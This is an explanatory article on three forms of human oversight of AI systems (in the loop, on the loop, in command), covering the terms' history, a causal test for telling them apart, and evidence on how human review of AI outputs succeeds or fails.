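# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command: three forms of oversight over AI systems

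## Where the three terms come from

Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command are three ways for people to keep authority over decisions that a machine makes or helps to make. All three are forms of human oversight, the supervision of an AI system by people who are prepared and able to reduce the harm it may do. The "loop" terms come from control engineering. The third is an old phrase for the authority of a captain or pilot, and it entered AI policy through a European advisory committee.

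A bank can use any of the three forms of oversight to stop fraudulent card payments. Suppose its software gives an online payment a high risk score. With a human in the loop, the software holds the payment in a queue until an analyst looks at the score and the customer's history and chooses to approve or block it. The point at which the process waits for the analyst is an approval step. With a human on the loop, the software shows analysts a notice that it will block the payment in one minute, and the block goes ahead unless they stop it. That minute is a veto window. Analysts can also undo the block afterwards, which is an override. The humans in command are the managers who decide whether the bank uses the software, for which payments, above what score, and when to withdraw it. They may never see a payment, and they can be in command of either of the other two arrangements. If nobody can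 affect a block before it takes effect, the human is out of the loop, even if the customer can complain the next morning.

The company that built and supplied the software is the provider, and the bank, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer.

### The operator as an amplifier

The loop in these phrases is a control loop. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has set, turns the heating on or off accordingly, and measures again. The output of each round changes the input of the next. A person can carry out one of the steps in such a loop. A sailor tracking a target sees the gap between the target and the sight and turns a control to close it, which moves the sight and changes the gap the sailor sees next.

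For *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched old documents by hand for the origins of the terms. The first distinct printed use of "human in the loop" they found is in a 1958 progress report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they think engineers were probably saying something like it by the mid-1940s. The early uses all relate to the precision and stability of systems for aiming weapons.

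What those engineers wanted from the human was an equation. To predict whether a loop will settle on its target or swing wildly about it, an engineer needs the transfer function of every component, meaning the mathematical relation between what goes in and what comes out. People make poor components in this respect because they adapt. Henry Birmingham and Franklin Taylor, writing in 1954, saw the advantage: an operator will make the best of a badly designed system. But the same adaptability means that an equation fitted to one operator at one set of controls fails for another operator at another set. Their remedy was to simplify the human's job until it was, ideally, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". An amplifier multiplies:

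output = *K* × error

with a fixed number *K*, the gain. It does not anticipate where the target will turn next.

Birmingham wanted to go further and replace the operator with machinery wherever feasible. He made an exception for people who had to be present anyway to monitor the machine for safety. They might as well do a component's work if they did it more efficiently. Safety monitoring was therefore there from the beginning, but Anderson and Fort argue that Birmingham and Taylor treated it separately, and that "human in the loop" meant a person acting as a component. The phrase now has nearly the opposite sense and is used to assure people that a person's judgement will have some influence.

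"Human in the loop" then took on several other meanings. By 1979 it could refer to someone who made the choices that a program for turning graphs into equations could not yet make well enough. In 1988 it described simulations in which people acted in real time. In machine learning, from about 1993, it meant a person who trains an algorithm, a sense that is still common and has little to do with approving decisions. Some writers in the 1990s used it for any human involvement.

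### Out of the loop, then on it

"Out of the loop" was already a cliché when it first appeared in print. In 1963 Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, listed "man out of the loop" among the catch phrases of the day and thought the argument over it was often about semantics. A 1966 author described a man being "mechanized out of the loop", and by 1988 the phrase was military jargon for removing people from a control system entirely.

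"Out of the loop" also acquired a different meaning. In a 2008 paper on ship navigation, the person out of the loop is still on the bridge and can retake control, but has lost track of events while the automation steered. This navigator lacks situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. In 2018, researchers on automated cars proposed a definition under which a driver with both hands on the wheel is out of the loop if the driver is not monitoring the road. The phrase can therefore mean either that the system lets nobody intervene or that somebody could intervene but is not attentive enough to be ready, and these two problems need different remedies.

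"On the loop" is a newer term. The earliest use that Anderson and Fort found, from 2000, concerns haptic devices that let users feel the exhibits of a virtual museum. The human in that case did not monitor or supervise anything. The familiar sense comes from work on drones. By 2009 the American military was using "man on the loop" for the supervisory control of unmanned aircraft, and in a 2011 paper on planning drone missions, a human monitors an algorithm as it plans. Within a year, another paper applied the phrase to people who actively guided the planning software. Writers on autonomous weapons have since defined the loop terms in their own ways, and Singapore's data protection commission preferred "human-over-the-loop" in its 2020 framework for AI.

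The dates in this history are the earliest that Anderson and Fort could find in the Internet Archive and Google Scholar, so the phrases may have been in use earlier. Whatever the exact dates, engineers, soldiers and computer scientists each adopted the terms for their own work, and Anderson and Fort found almost no one who disputed anyone else's usage.

### Command in the cockpit

Aviation had meanwhile developed a vocabulary for the same problems. Billings (1991) made "The human operator must be in command" the first principle of *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA technical memorandum. The argument starts from the pilot's responsibility for the safety of the flight. American regulations give the pilot nearly unlimited authority to match. To use that authority, Billings argues, the pilot must be involved in the operation, which requires information about it. The pilot must also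 be able to monitor the automation, which is possible only if it behaves predictably enough for the pilot to notice when something is abnormal.

Billings had in mind accidents like the crashes at Detroit and Dallas. Before both, the crews apparently did not check that their aircraft were correctly set up for take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. Such warnings were meant to back up the crew's own checks, but after they had worked reliably for a long time, pilots had come to treat them as the main safeguard. Researchers now use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, including when an alarm fails to sound.

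The memorandum also distinguishes two ways of managing a capable machine. Under *management by consent*, the automation works towards its given goals but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. The Airbus A320, the first example Billings knew of, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under *management by exception*, the automation does everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects. The first is essentially the approval step, and the second the veto. Billings leaned towards consent because it keeps pilots involved, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to stop the consent from becoming "perfunctory". This is now usually called rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs routinely without judging them.

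Command in this sense covers one aircraft in flight, not an airline's decision whether to buy it. Billings did see, though, that design can move authority from pilots to designers. He wrote that hard limits put the designers "in the position of ultimate command". The A320's computers imposed such limits, stopping pilots from exceeding certain angles of bank and pitch, while the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 let pilots exceed some of its limits by applying extra force to the controls.

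### Ten levels of automation

Billings presented control and management as a continuum from flying by hand to fully autonomous operation. The best-known scale of this kind has ten steps and goes back to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. Most people cite it from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does |
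|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
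| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The bank's first arrangement is level 5 and its second is level 6. The difference between these levels matters more than any other in the table because it determines what happens when an analyst does nothing. The action is stopped at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the scale covers only what people are told about the action, not whether they can still undo it.

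Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help people decide which functions to automate and how far, because they held that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them. They therefore applied levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The bank's software, for example, might gather and score payments with no human help while a person makes every choice to block, a difference that a single level for the whole system would not show.

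Human-in-command has no row in the table because the scale describes how a person and a computer share a task. The person in command chooses which row applies, or decides that the computer should have no part in the task.

### The European definitions of 2019

That wider sense of command reached AI policy on 31 May 2017, when the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and other civil society groups, adopted *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion drawn up on its own initiative. The EESC announced it with a call for a "human-in-command approach". Catelijne Muller, the rapporteur who drafted the opinion, explained that under this approach people should have technical control and also command "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including whether they want machines to do certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions.

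Anderson and Fort concluded that the EU's expert group on AI had coined or borrowed "human in command" in 2019. They knew of only a few informal online uses from 2017 on, all connected with that group. But the EESC published its opinion in the EU's Official Journal in August 2017, about ten months before the group existed, so the group is much more likely to have borrowed the term. Its meaning was not quite settled between 2017 and 2019. In June 2018, according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller wanted people to make the high-risk decisions, with a machine's help if necessary. A machine could make other decisions if a human could explain its reasons, and she described this second arrangement as having a human "in command".

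The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI that same month, with 52 members. Smuha, who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that its task was to turn abstract principles into steps that developers and users of AI could follow. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed a requirement called "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". After receiving more than 500 comments, the group replaced this with "Human agency and oversight" in the final text. The guidelines were voluntary, and binding duties came later with the EU's AI Act.

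The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) present the three approaches as ways to achieve oversight, and define them as follows:

- Human-in-the-loop is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system. In many cases, the guidelines add immediately, this is "neither possible nor desirable".
- Human-on-the-loop is the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system, together with monitoring of its operation.
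- Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. That can include a decision not to use it, to set how much discretion people have while it runs, or to make sure that someone can override it.

The caveat in the first definition is easy to miss because people often cite "human in the loop" as the ideal. If a bank sent every card payment to an analyst, customers would be left waiting at the till, and the analysts would soon approve payments by reflex.

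The second definition is awkward because, read literally, it lets people intervene while the system is being designed but only watch once it runs. An engineer who adjusts the bank's fraud model every spring and reads a monthly report would satisfy it, but could not save a customer from a wrongful block. The drone operators' sense of the phrase, which is now the usual one, requires a person who can stop, change or reverse what the system is doing, and the definition omits this. Changing the design is a real form of control, but it affects future decisions and is a more natural role for the people who decide how the system is used.

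Anderson and Fort object to all three terms because the definitions place the human outside the machine, as its overseer, and leave out the older, less comfortable idea of the human as one of its parts. This is more a reason to remember that history than to drop the terms. An analyst who clears hundreds of alerts a shift by pressing the same button has become very like Birmingham's amplifier, whatever the bank's policy calls the job. Anderson and Fort also find "in command" so general that almost any relation between people and AI would fit it. This objection has some force, since the definition covers everything from a system's effect on society to the override of one decision.

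The phrase "every decision cycle" also implies that a system's work comes in countable decisions, as card payments do. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by using software tools, with little or no instruction at each step. In response to one request, it may search files, write code and send messages. Someone must decide which of those steps count as decisions before anyone can be in the loop for them.

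## A test for telling the three forms apart

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes being in the loop from being on it by what the person causes rather than where they stand. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce an output without them. A person is on the loop if the system produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. For most systems, the quickest way to apply the test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

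Baum and Laux wanted a sharper test because computer scientists use "human in the loop" for different jobs. The term can mean an annotator who repeatedly labels the examples a learning system is least certain about, or a manager who could in theory override a program's hiring recommendation. The learning process needs the annotator's labels, but the hiring process will run even if the manager ignores every recommendation.

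### The gate and the switch

The full definitions concern a person *H* and a decision process *P*:

- *H* is in the loop of *P* if no run of *P* can effectively generate an output without *H*'s contribution.
- *H* is on the loop of *P* if every default run of *P* effectively generates an output, but there is a possible run in which *H* intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides that output, or changes *P* itself.

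In a default run, nobody outside the process intervenes. "Effectively" means that the output takes effect, so a block waiting for an analyst's approval does not yet count. The output may be a decision, a prediction, a recommendation or a piece of text.

Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The change from one to the other falls between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-step automation scale. At level 5 the system acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux consider this a change in kind, because the person stops being a necessary part of the process and becomes an outside check on it, whereas the scale presents it as one more increase in machine authority.

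The test is most useful when a system's labels are misleading. Suppose the bank's queue is headed "awaiting approval", but the software carries out its own recommendation on any payment that nobody has looked at within a day. The analysts are then on the loop, with one day to veto each payment, even though their screens look the same as they would if approval were required.

If any one of ten analysts can approve a payment, no single analyst is necessary, so *H* has to stand for the role rather than a named person. Many systems also decide routine cases alone and refer doubtful ones to a person. The whole system then fits neither definition, because some runs finish without anyone acting and others stall until someone does. It makes sense to treat routine and referred cases as separate processes. A person is in the loop for the referred cases and may or may not be on the loop for the routine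 ones.

A single incident can't show which arrangement is in place. When an analyst on the loop cancels a block, that analyst is causally necessary for the outcome, just as an analyst in the loop would be. Telling the two apart requires looking at all the outputs, because a person in the loop is necessary for every one, while a person on the loop is necessary only for those they change. So a bank that lists the mistakes its staff caught has not shown that anyone approved the other decisions.

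### Live, after the event and in advance

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop control by when the person acts. In *synchronous* control, someone watches the system run and can step in at once. In *asynchronous* control, someone reads the logs afterward, each day or week, and corrects the system's future behavior. In *anticipatory* control, someone sets limits in advance, such as rules and permissions, and nobody watches while the system acts within them.

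Control is live, rather than after the event, if the person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. Baum and Laux therefore count a periodic review as live, with a delay, if it happens before the decisions go out. Their example is a batch of decisions released only after review, which by their own test looks more like an approval step. The reviewer is in the loop if the batch is held until someone reviews it, and on the loop only if it goes out at the scheduled time even when no one has.

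*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of control after the event. Over a three-month lecture period, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed anonymised logs of conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. They had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The students had already read the answers, so the tutors could only hope to change what the assistant told students later. Even that was doubtful, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it alter the assistant that students used, and the feedback was used to update the model only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

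Faas and colleagues classify this as asynchronous on-the-loop control. On a strict reading of the definition, though, a reviewer whose comments cannot change the process is not on the loop. The tutors were close to that position for much of the term.

Only live control can change a particular decision before it takes effect. Someone who reviews a process weekly may therefore be on the loop for the process even though everyone is out of the loop for each decision in it. The scheme does not clearly cover an analyst who undoes yesterday's block and releases the money, because this reverses a particular decision after it has already had some effect. It is natural to count this as on-the-loop control, but its value depends on what the customer lost overnight.

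Limits set in advance are the least familiar of the three. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, illustrate them with the head of a research group whose AI agent sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each item would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Instead, the researcher writes what they call a normative agenda, which covers:

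- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which come first when they conflict;
- what it may and may not do;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must hand control back to a person.

At the end of the week, the researcher looks at the pattern of refused meetings. Each refusal may have been reasonable, but most may have been to students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The researcher cares about supervising students but had not thought to write that down, and so revises the agenda.

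Every design choice restricts what a system can do later, so this category could easily include all of engineering. Baum and Laux exclude ordinary design by setting three conditions. The limits must apply to a process in live operation, they must suit a specific deployment, and, most importantly, someone must be able to revise them based on how the system behaves. Fixing a setting permanently therefore counts as design rather than oversight. The engineer who adjusts the bank's fraud model every spring meets this standard and exercises a form of on-the-loop control.

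### Which process?

The definitions classify a person only in relation to a process, and one person may have several roles in the same machine. Baum and Laux show this with a driver in a partly autonomous car.

| Process | If the driver does nothing | The driver's role |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the destination | The car cannot choose or change it | In the loop |
| Changing lanes | The car does not change lanes | In the loop |
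| Routing around traffic | The car picks a route | On the loop, live |
| One emergency stop | The car brakes, too fast for anyone to correct it | Out of the loop |
| The car's emergency braking in general | The car brakes according to its current settings | On the loop, through limits set in advance |

The last row assumes that the driver can adjust settings such as the distance at which braking begins, perhaps within a range fixed by law. Baum and Laux say only that the driver has no meaningful live control over a single emergency stop. That position is usually called "out of the loop".

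Whether this car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which process is meant. The same is true of older technology. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a card from a British military ethics tool made with the defence laboratory Dstl, describes an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and decides to fire, so the pilot is in the loop for the launch. The pilot is not in the loop for the guidance, because the missile then flies to the expected area, finds the target with its own radar and calculates the interception itself.

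This flexibility makes it easy to overstate how much human oversight a system has. The bank's software holds a payment without asking anyone, and an analyst then decides whether to block it. The bank can truthfully say that an analyst approves every block, but nobody is in the loop for the hold, which is just as bad for a customer at the till. At the other extreme, *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on human control, observes that for systems embedded in society "the loop" can widen to cover everything from development to deployment and beyond. Nearly everyone who worked on the fraud software could claim to be in a loop that wide. It is better to start with what happens to the person affected, here the failed payment, and then ask who could have stopped it.

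### Sign-offs, silent watchers and double roles

Anyone whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, even an analyst who approves every case without reading it. The test identifies a person's position but doesn't measure how well they fill it. Baum and Laux insist that rubber-stamping is not oversight, and they argue that oversight in the legal sense is a form of on-the-loop control.

Suppose instead that the analyst watches every decision but need not approve any, and never finds a reason to intervene. The analyst has then changed no output, but the job is still useful because the analyst would have stopped a faulty one. In practice, a record with no interventions looks the same whether the analyst was alert or asleep, and only a faulty output, real or planted, will show which.

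One person can also hold both roles. A driver who must set the destination is in the loop for that choice, but is also supposed to watch the automated driving and take over if it fails. Users of AI agents are often in this position. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the expectation that these users will prevent unintended harm comes from aviation, and the expectation that they will authorise consequential actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Developers may also use the same interactions to train the model, as in human-in-the-loop machine learning.

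Baum and Laux allow these combinations but warn that they create a conflict. Someone whose action keeps a process going is part of it, which makes them familiar with the work but may make it hard for them to judge it from outside. Where no second person is available to watch each decision, Baum and Laux suggest two remedies, though neither removes the conflict. Someone independent can review the overall pattern of decisions or check compliance with the law, and the system can show the user where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

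A person in either role is most useful as a check on the system if they can reach a view without it, but the causal test does not measure this. Baum and Laux therefore also distinguish complementary from hybrid arrangements. In a *complementary* arrangement, the person could in principle reach the same judgement by other means, like a judge who sees a risk score but also knows the case and the law. In a *hybrid* arrangement, the judgement depends on the system, as when a surgeon sees the boundaries of tissue through an augmented-reality display.

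Baum and Laux's most worrying example is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. The clinician is on the loop and can override the system's priorities, but after long use has learned to recognise danger partly from the system's predictions, and so may well overlook the same patients the system does. The distinction is a matter of degree, and they leave it to empirical research to measure.

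### Where "in command" belongs

Baum and Laux do not define "in command", but their method suggests where it fits. The fraud software could not have blocked any payment if the bank's managers had not decided to use it, so the managers seem to be in the loop. They also seem to be on the loop, because they can switch the software off and the definition of on-the-loop control includes changes to the process itself.

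Baum and Laux avoid the first result by applying the test only to what people do while the system is operating. Otherwise, the programmers who wrote the software would also be in the loop for every payment. The second result is harder to avoid, because a manager who reads the monthly figures and withdraws the software does seem to exercise control after the event.

Who is in command again depends on which process is being overseen. Blocking payments is one process, and deciding whether and on what terms the bank should have software that does this is another. The second kind of process produces authorisations, conditions and withdrawals, and the people with authority over it are in command. The causal test works here too. If no department may adopt an AI system until the board agrees, the board is in the loop for adoption. If departments adopt systems freely but the board can cancel them,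 the board is on the loop. If a system's contract renews automatically every year and nobody has the power to end it, nobody is in command, even if the organisation chart shows someone in charge.

On this account, human command can be combined with an approval step, a veto window or neither. The managers might let the software block payments instantly, before an analyst could step in. They would still be in command of it, but that would not help a customer whose payment had just failed.

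Command is harder to separate from limits set in advance, because people in command usually set limits too. Someone who only sets limits shapes how the system acts, while someone in command can also decide that it should not be used. The driver can adjust the braking distance but has no say in whether carmakers may sell cars that brake by themselves. At the bank, a fraud team that moves the risk threshold within an approved band is setting a limit, but the managers who approved the band are in command because they could also scrap the software.

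Baum and colleagues draw the boundary differently, treating the decision whether to deploy an agent as part of anticipatory oversight. If nobody can make a system possible to oversee properly, they say, the person responsible should hold off on deploying it. This suits their example, in which one researcher chooses the agent, instructs it and reviews its work. But they leave aside cases where an institution is in charge, and they acknowledge that an employer, a funder or a regulator may dictate part of what the researcher writes. In an organisation, the person who writes the limits often has no power to reject the system, and using one term for both kinds of authority would hide this.

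### Rival usages

Not everyone uses the terms this way. Writers agree reasonably well on the first two, but much less on "in command". *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), reports that the first two are most commonly distinguished by whether human participation is necessary (in the loop) or optional (on the loop), which is close to the causal test.

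Some authors use "human-in-command" for the most hands-on form of oversight. *Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023) equates it with "human autonomy", in which a person takes an active part in every decision and has a very heavy workload. Its examples are using a calculator and putting a text through a translation app. By the causal test, these users are in the loop, because the calculator does nothing until someone presses a key. But the white paper also describes people in command as supervising a system's operation and "its deployment status", which is much closer to the wider sense of the term. Kopeinik and colleagues themselves complain that the field's terms are vague and inconsistent.

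Another approach, from *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), ties each form to a level of risk, based on how much a system's output influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Human-in-command is for the highest risks, human-in-the-loop for medium and medium-high risks, and human-on-the-loop for low and medium risks. Software that recommends whether to grant a loan scores high on both influence and consequences, so a loan officer should be in command. Software that predicts which students will struggle scores high on influence but medium on consequences, so a counsellor should be in the loop. Software that schedules hospital appointments only needs staff on the loop.

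However, the loan officer and the counsellor have nearly the same job. Each reviews a recommendation before anyone acts on it, which puts both in the loop. Only the loan officer can also control when the bank uses the software and pause it if it proves biased. That power is command in the sense used here, but the person reviewing loans need not be the one who holds it. The scheme is also inconsistent about its own example, since elsewhere Kandikatla and Radeljić say that credit approvals typically call for a human in the loop. Their ranking is best read as advice on how much control a risk warrants, and it cannot be used to identify the form of control a system already has.

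Many authors avoid "in command" and write of a human *over* the loop, but they disagree about what that means too. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), people over the loop set objectives and review overall performance. They can oversee a great many decisions but notice harm to individuals late. Lazaros and colleagues describe a scheme in which a human over the loop has power over a system's goals and constraints. The British military card uses the phrase for someone with strategic oversight who may have less information, and less ability to intervene, than a person on the loop. Moving from "on" to "over" the loop can therefore increase or reduce a person's authority, depending on the author's definition.

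The scheme that Lazaros and colleagues describe also includes people *under* the loop, whose behaviour an AI system controls or influences, and people *along* it, who work in parallel with an AI system. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) warn in *Preposition Salad* that such inconsistent terms leave it unclear what kind of oversight anyone intends. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that in several so-called human-in-the-loop systems, the person is in control and the AI only assists, so the AI is in the loop.

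### Can the terms carry ethical weight?

Anderson and Fort think the vocabulary can't be fixed for ethical purposes. Their survey lists ten meanings of "human in the loop" and eight of "human out of the loop", and they argue that nobody can build an ethics on terms with such unstable meanings. They also see an underlying contradiction between the human as a component for engineers to replace and the human as an overseer whose authority ethicists want to protect. They think terms that measure how far people have been removed from a system are a poor basis for an ethics of people's relations with it.

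The causal account deals well with the complaint about inconsistency. It gives two of the terms definitions that people from different fields can apply to the same system, and it explains many disagreements as the result of people discussing different processes. People may still not adopt those definitions, and "in command" has to be defined separately.

The test also partly resolves the contradiction by assigning the component and the overseer to different roles. Baum and Laux say that a person in the loop is an "actor" within the process and part of its operating logic. When one person is both component and overseer, they treat the tension as a problem for designers to solve. But the test gives no reason to keep a person in either role. If a company replaced every analyst with software, the test would accurately record the change but provide no grounds for objecting to it.

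Anderson and Fort propose rating people's roles in the community that produces a technology from 1 to 3 on each of three counts: whether the community treats them as replaceable or builds on their particular skills, how much they shape the design, and how long their contribution lasts. A safety monitor in a self-driving car, who has basic training and a red button, scores 1 on the first two counts. They write that this monitor is in command in the sense of being able to shut the system down, but not "really" in command.

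Unlike the causal test, the low score shows that the monitor had no part in shaping the system. But the scale doesn't measure the ability to stop the car, which the monitor has and a developer with top marks on all three counts may lack.

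## Human-in-the-loop: how approving each decision works and fails

An approval step doesn't guarantee fewer wrong decisions. Whether it helps depends on what the reviewer sees, how much time they have, what options they have, and whether anyone finds out later who was right. It also depends on how often the software is wrong, because even a conscientious reviewer can make a good system's decisions worse.

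### From the alert to the record

When the bank's software holds a payment for approval, the analyst's screen shows the payment, its risk score and usually a recommendation. People who see a recommendation before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect may be smaller in a real clinic, because systems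 in clinical use err far less often and no patient's care depended on these ratings.

The screen may also list reasons for the recommendation. These help less than expected, because many explanation methods only approximate how the system reached its answer, after it has produced it. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust without making it easier to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

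Reviewers can also miss errors because the software didn't flag them. The bank's queue contains only flagged payments, so the analyst cannot catch a fraud that the software let through. A radiologist sees the whole image, but the absence of an AI prompt can still mislead. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

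To disagree for a good reason, the analyst needs something to compare with the recommendation. The customer's past spending may help, and a phone call to the customer often settles the matter. If the screen shows only the score and the few facts behind it, the analyst can do little more than repeat the software's calculation. Some faults are hard to see in any single case, however much evidence the reviewer has. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model for predicting sepsis before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen those alerts one patient at a time, so Sánchez thinks they could not judge the model as a whole.

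Time determines how much of this evidence the analyst can use. An analyst who must clear 400 payments in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, if they take no breaks. If a phone call takes five minutes, 96 calls would fill the whole shift. Adding more approvals makes this worse, as users of AI agents have found when they develop "approval fatigue". A slow queue also keeps customers waiting.

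The analyst then has to choose. If the only options are "block" and "release", an unsure analyst has to guess, so it helps if they can also ask for more information or a colleague's opinion. If blocking takes one click but releasing a payment requires a written justification, tired analysts will tend to block. Analysts who expect to be blamed for releasing a fraudulent payment will also tend to block.

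Finally, the bank records the choice. A log with only a name, a time and the word "approved" cannot show whether anyone judged the case. Daniel Sokol, whose 2026 article on medical ethics Sánchez cites, recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and give a reason other than the advice itself. The bank also needs to find out which payments were fraudulent. Otherwise it cannot tell whether an analyst who overturns 3% of recommendations is correcting errors or introducing them. It should check some of the cases in which the analyst and the software agreed, because those include the errors that the analyst missed. In some kinds of work, some outcomes can never be known. A lender, for example, can see whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have.

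### When review adds errors

Suppose a system is wrong in a share *p* of its decisions. A reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *o* of the correct outputs. The errors left at the end are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

final error rate = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*o*

Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*o*

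The formula assumes that each decision has two possible answers, such as block or release, so that overturning a wrong one makes it right.

In a hypothetical case, a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% wrong, and a human reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the correct ones. The system therefore makes 50 errors and the reviewer adds 19. A reviewer who catches 30% of the system's errors corrects 15, so the total rises from 50 to 54, while one who catches 60% corrects 30, so the total falls to 39. Review reduces the total only if the reviewer catches more than 38% of the system's errors.

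The table adds a better and a worse system, with the same 2% of correct outputs wrongly overturned.

| System's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors before review | Errors removed | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 60% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| 20% | 60% | 200 | 120 | 16 | 96 |

The reviewer who catches 30% of errors ends up with more errors than a colleague who approves everything and leaves all 50 in place. Because correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to one, the reviewer has to be 19 times as likely to overturn an error as to overturn a correct output just to break even. Someone who cannot tell the two apart overturns both at the same rate, which helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

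A reviewer can go from useful to harmful when the system improves, even if the reviewer performs as well as before. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a system's errors but wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, review reduces the errors in 1,000 decisions from 200 to 96. If the system improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, review increases them from 10 to about 24. Even a reviewer who caught every error would then leave about 20, all of them correct decisions wrongly overturned. A bank that upgrades its fraud software therefore has reason to reconsider its approval step, even if its analysts are as good as ever.

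An error count gives every error equal weight, but errors are rarely equally harmful. Releasing a payment that empties someone's savings account is much worse than delaying the purchase of a pair of shoes. The reviewer who removes 15 errors and introduces 19 would still reduce the total harm if the average error removed were more than about 1.3 times as harmful as the average error introduced. A full calculation would also include the analysts' pay and the effects of the delay.

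Measuring *c* and *o* for real people is difficult. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports that experienced physicians in a 2004 study of mammograms failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of the wrong advice they received, which puts *c* between 52% and 67%. Those values would pass the invented test above, but without *o* we can't tell whether the physicians' review did more good than harm.

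The value of *c* may not be stable either. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists who had begun to use AI routinely to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When they worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients or the season might account for some of the drop. But if the endoscopists did lose skill, long use of a system could weaken the ability people need to review it.

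### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would catch an AI's errors as it became less reliable. Forty-eight participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians) each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

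Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half had to answer first and could then revise. Requiring an answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which is meant to make people think a case through before advice can anchor them.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away.

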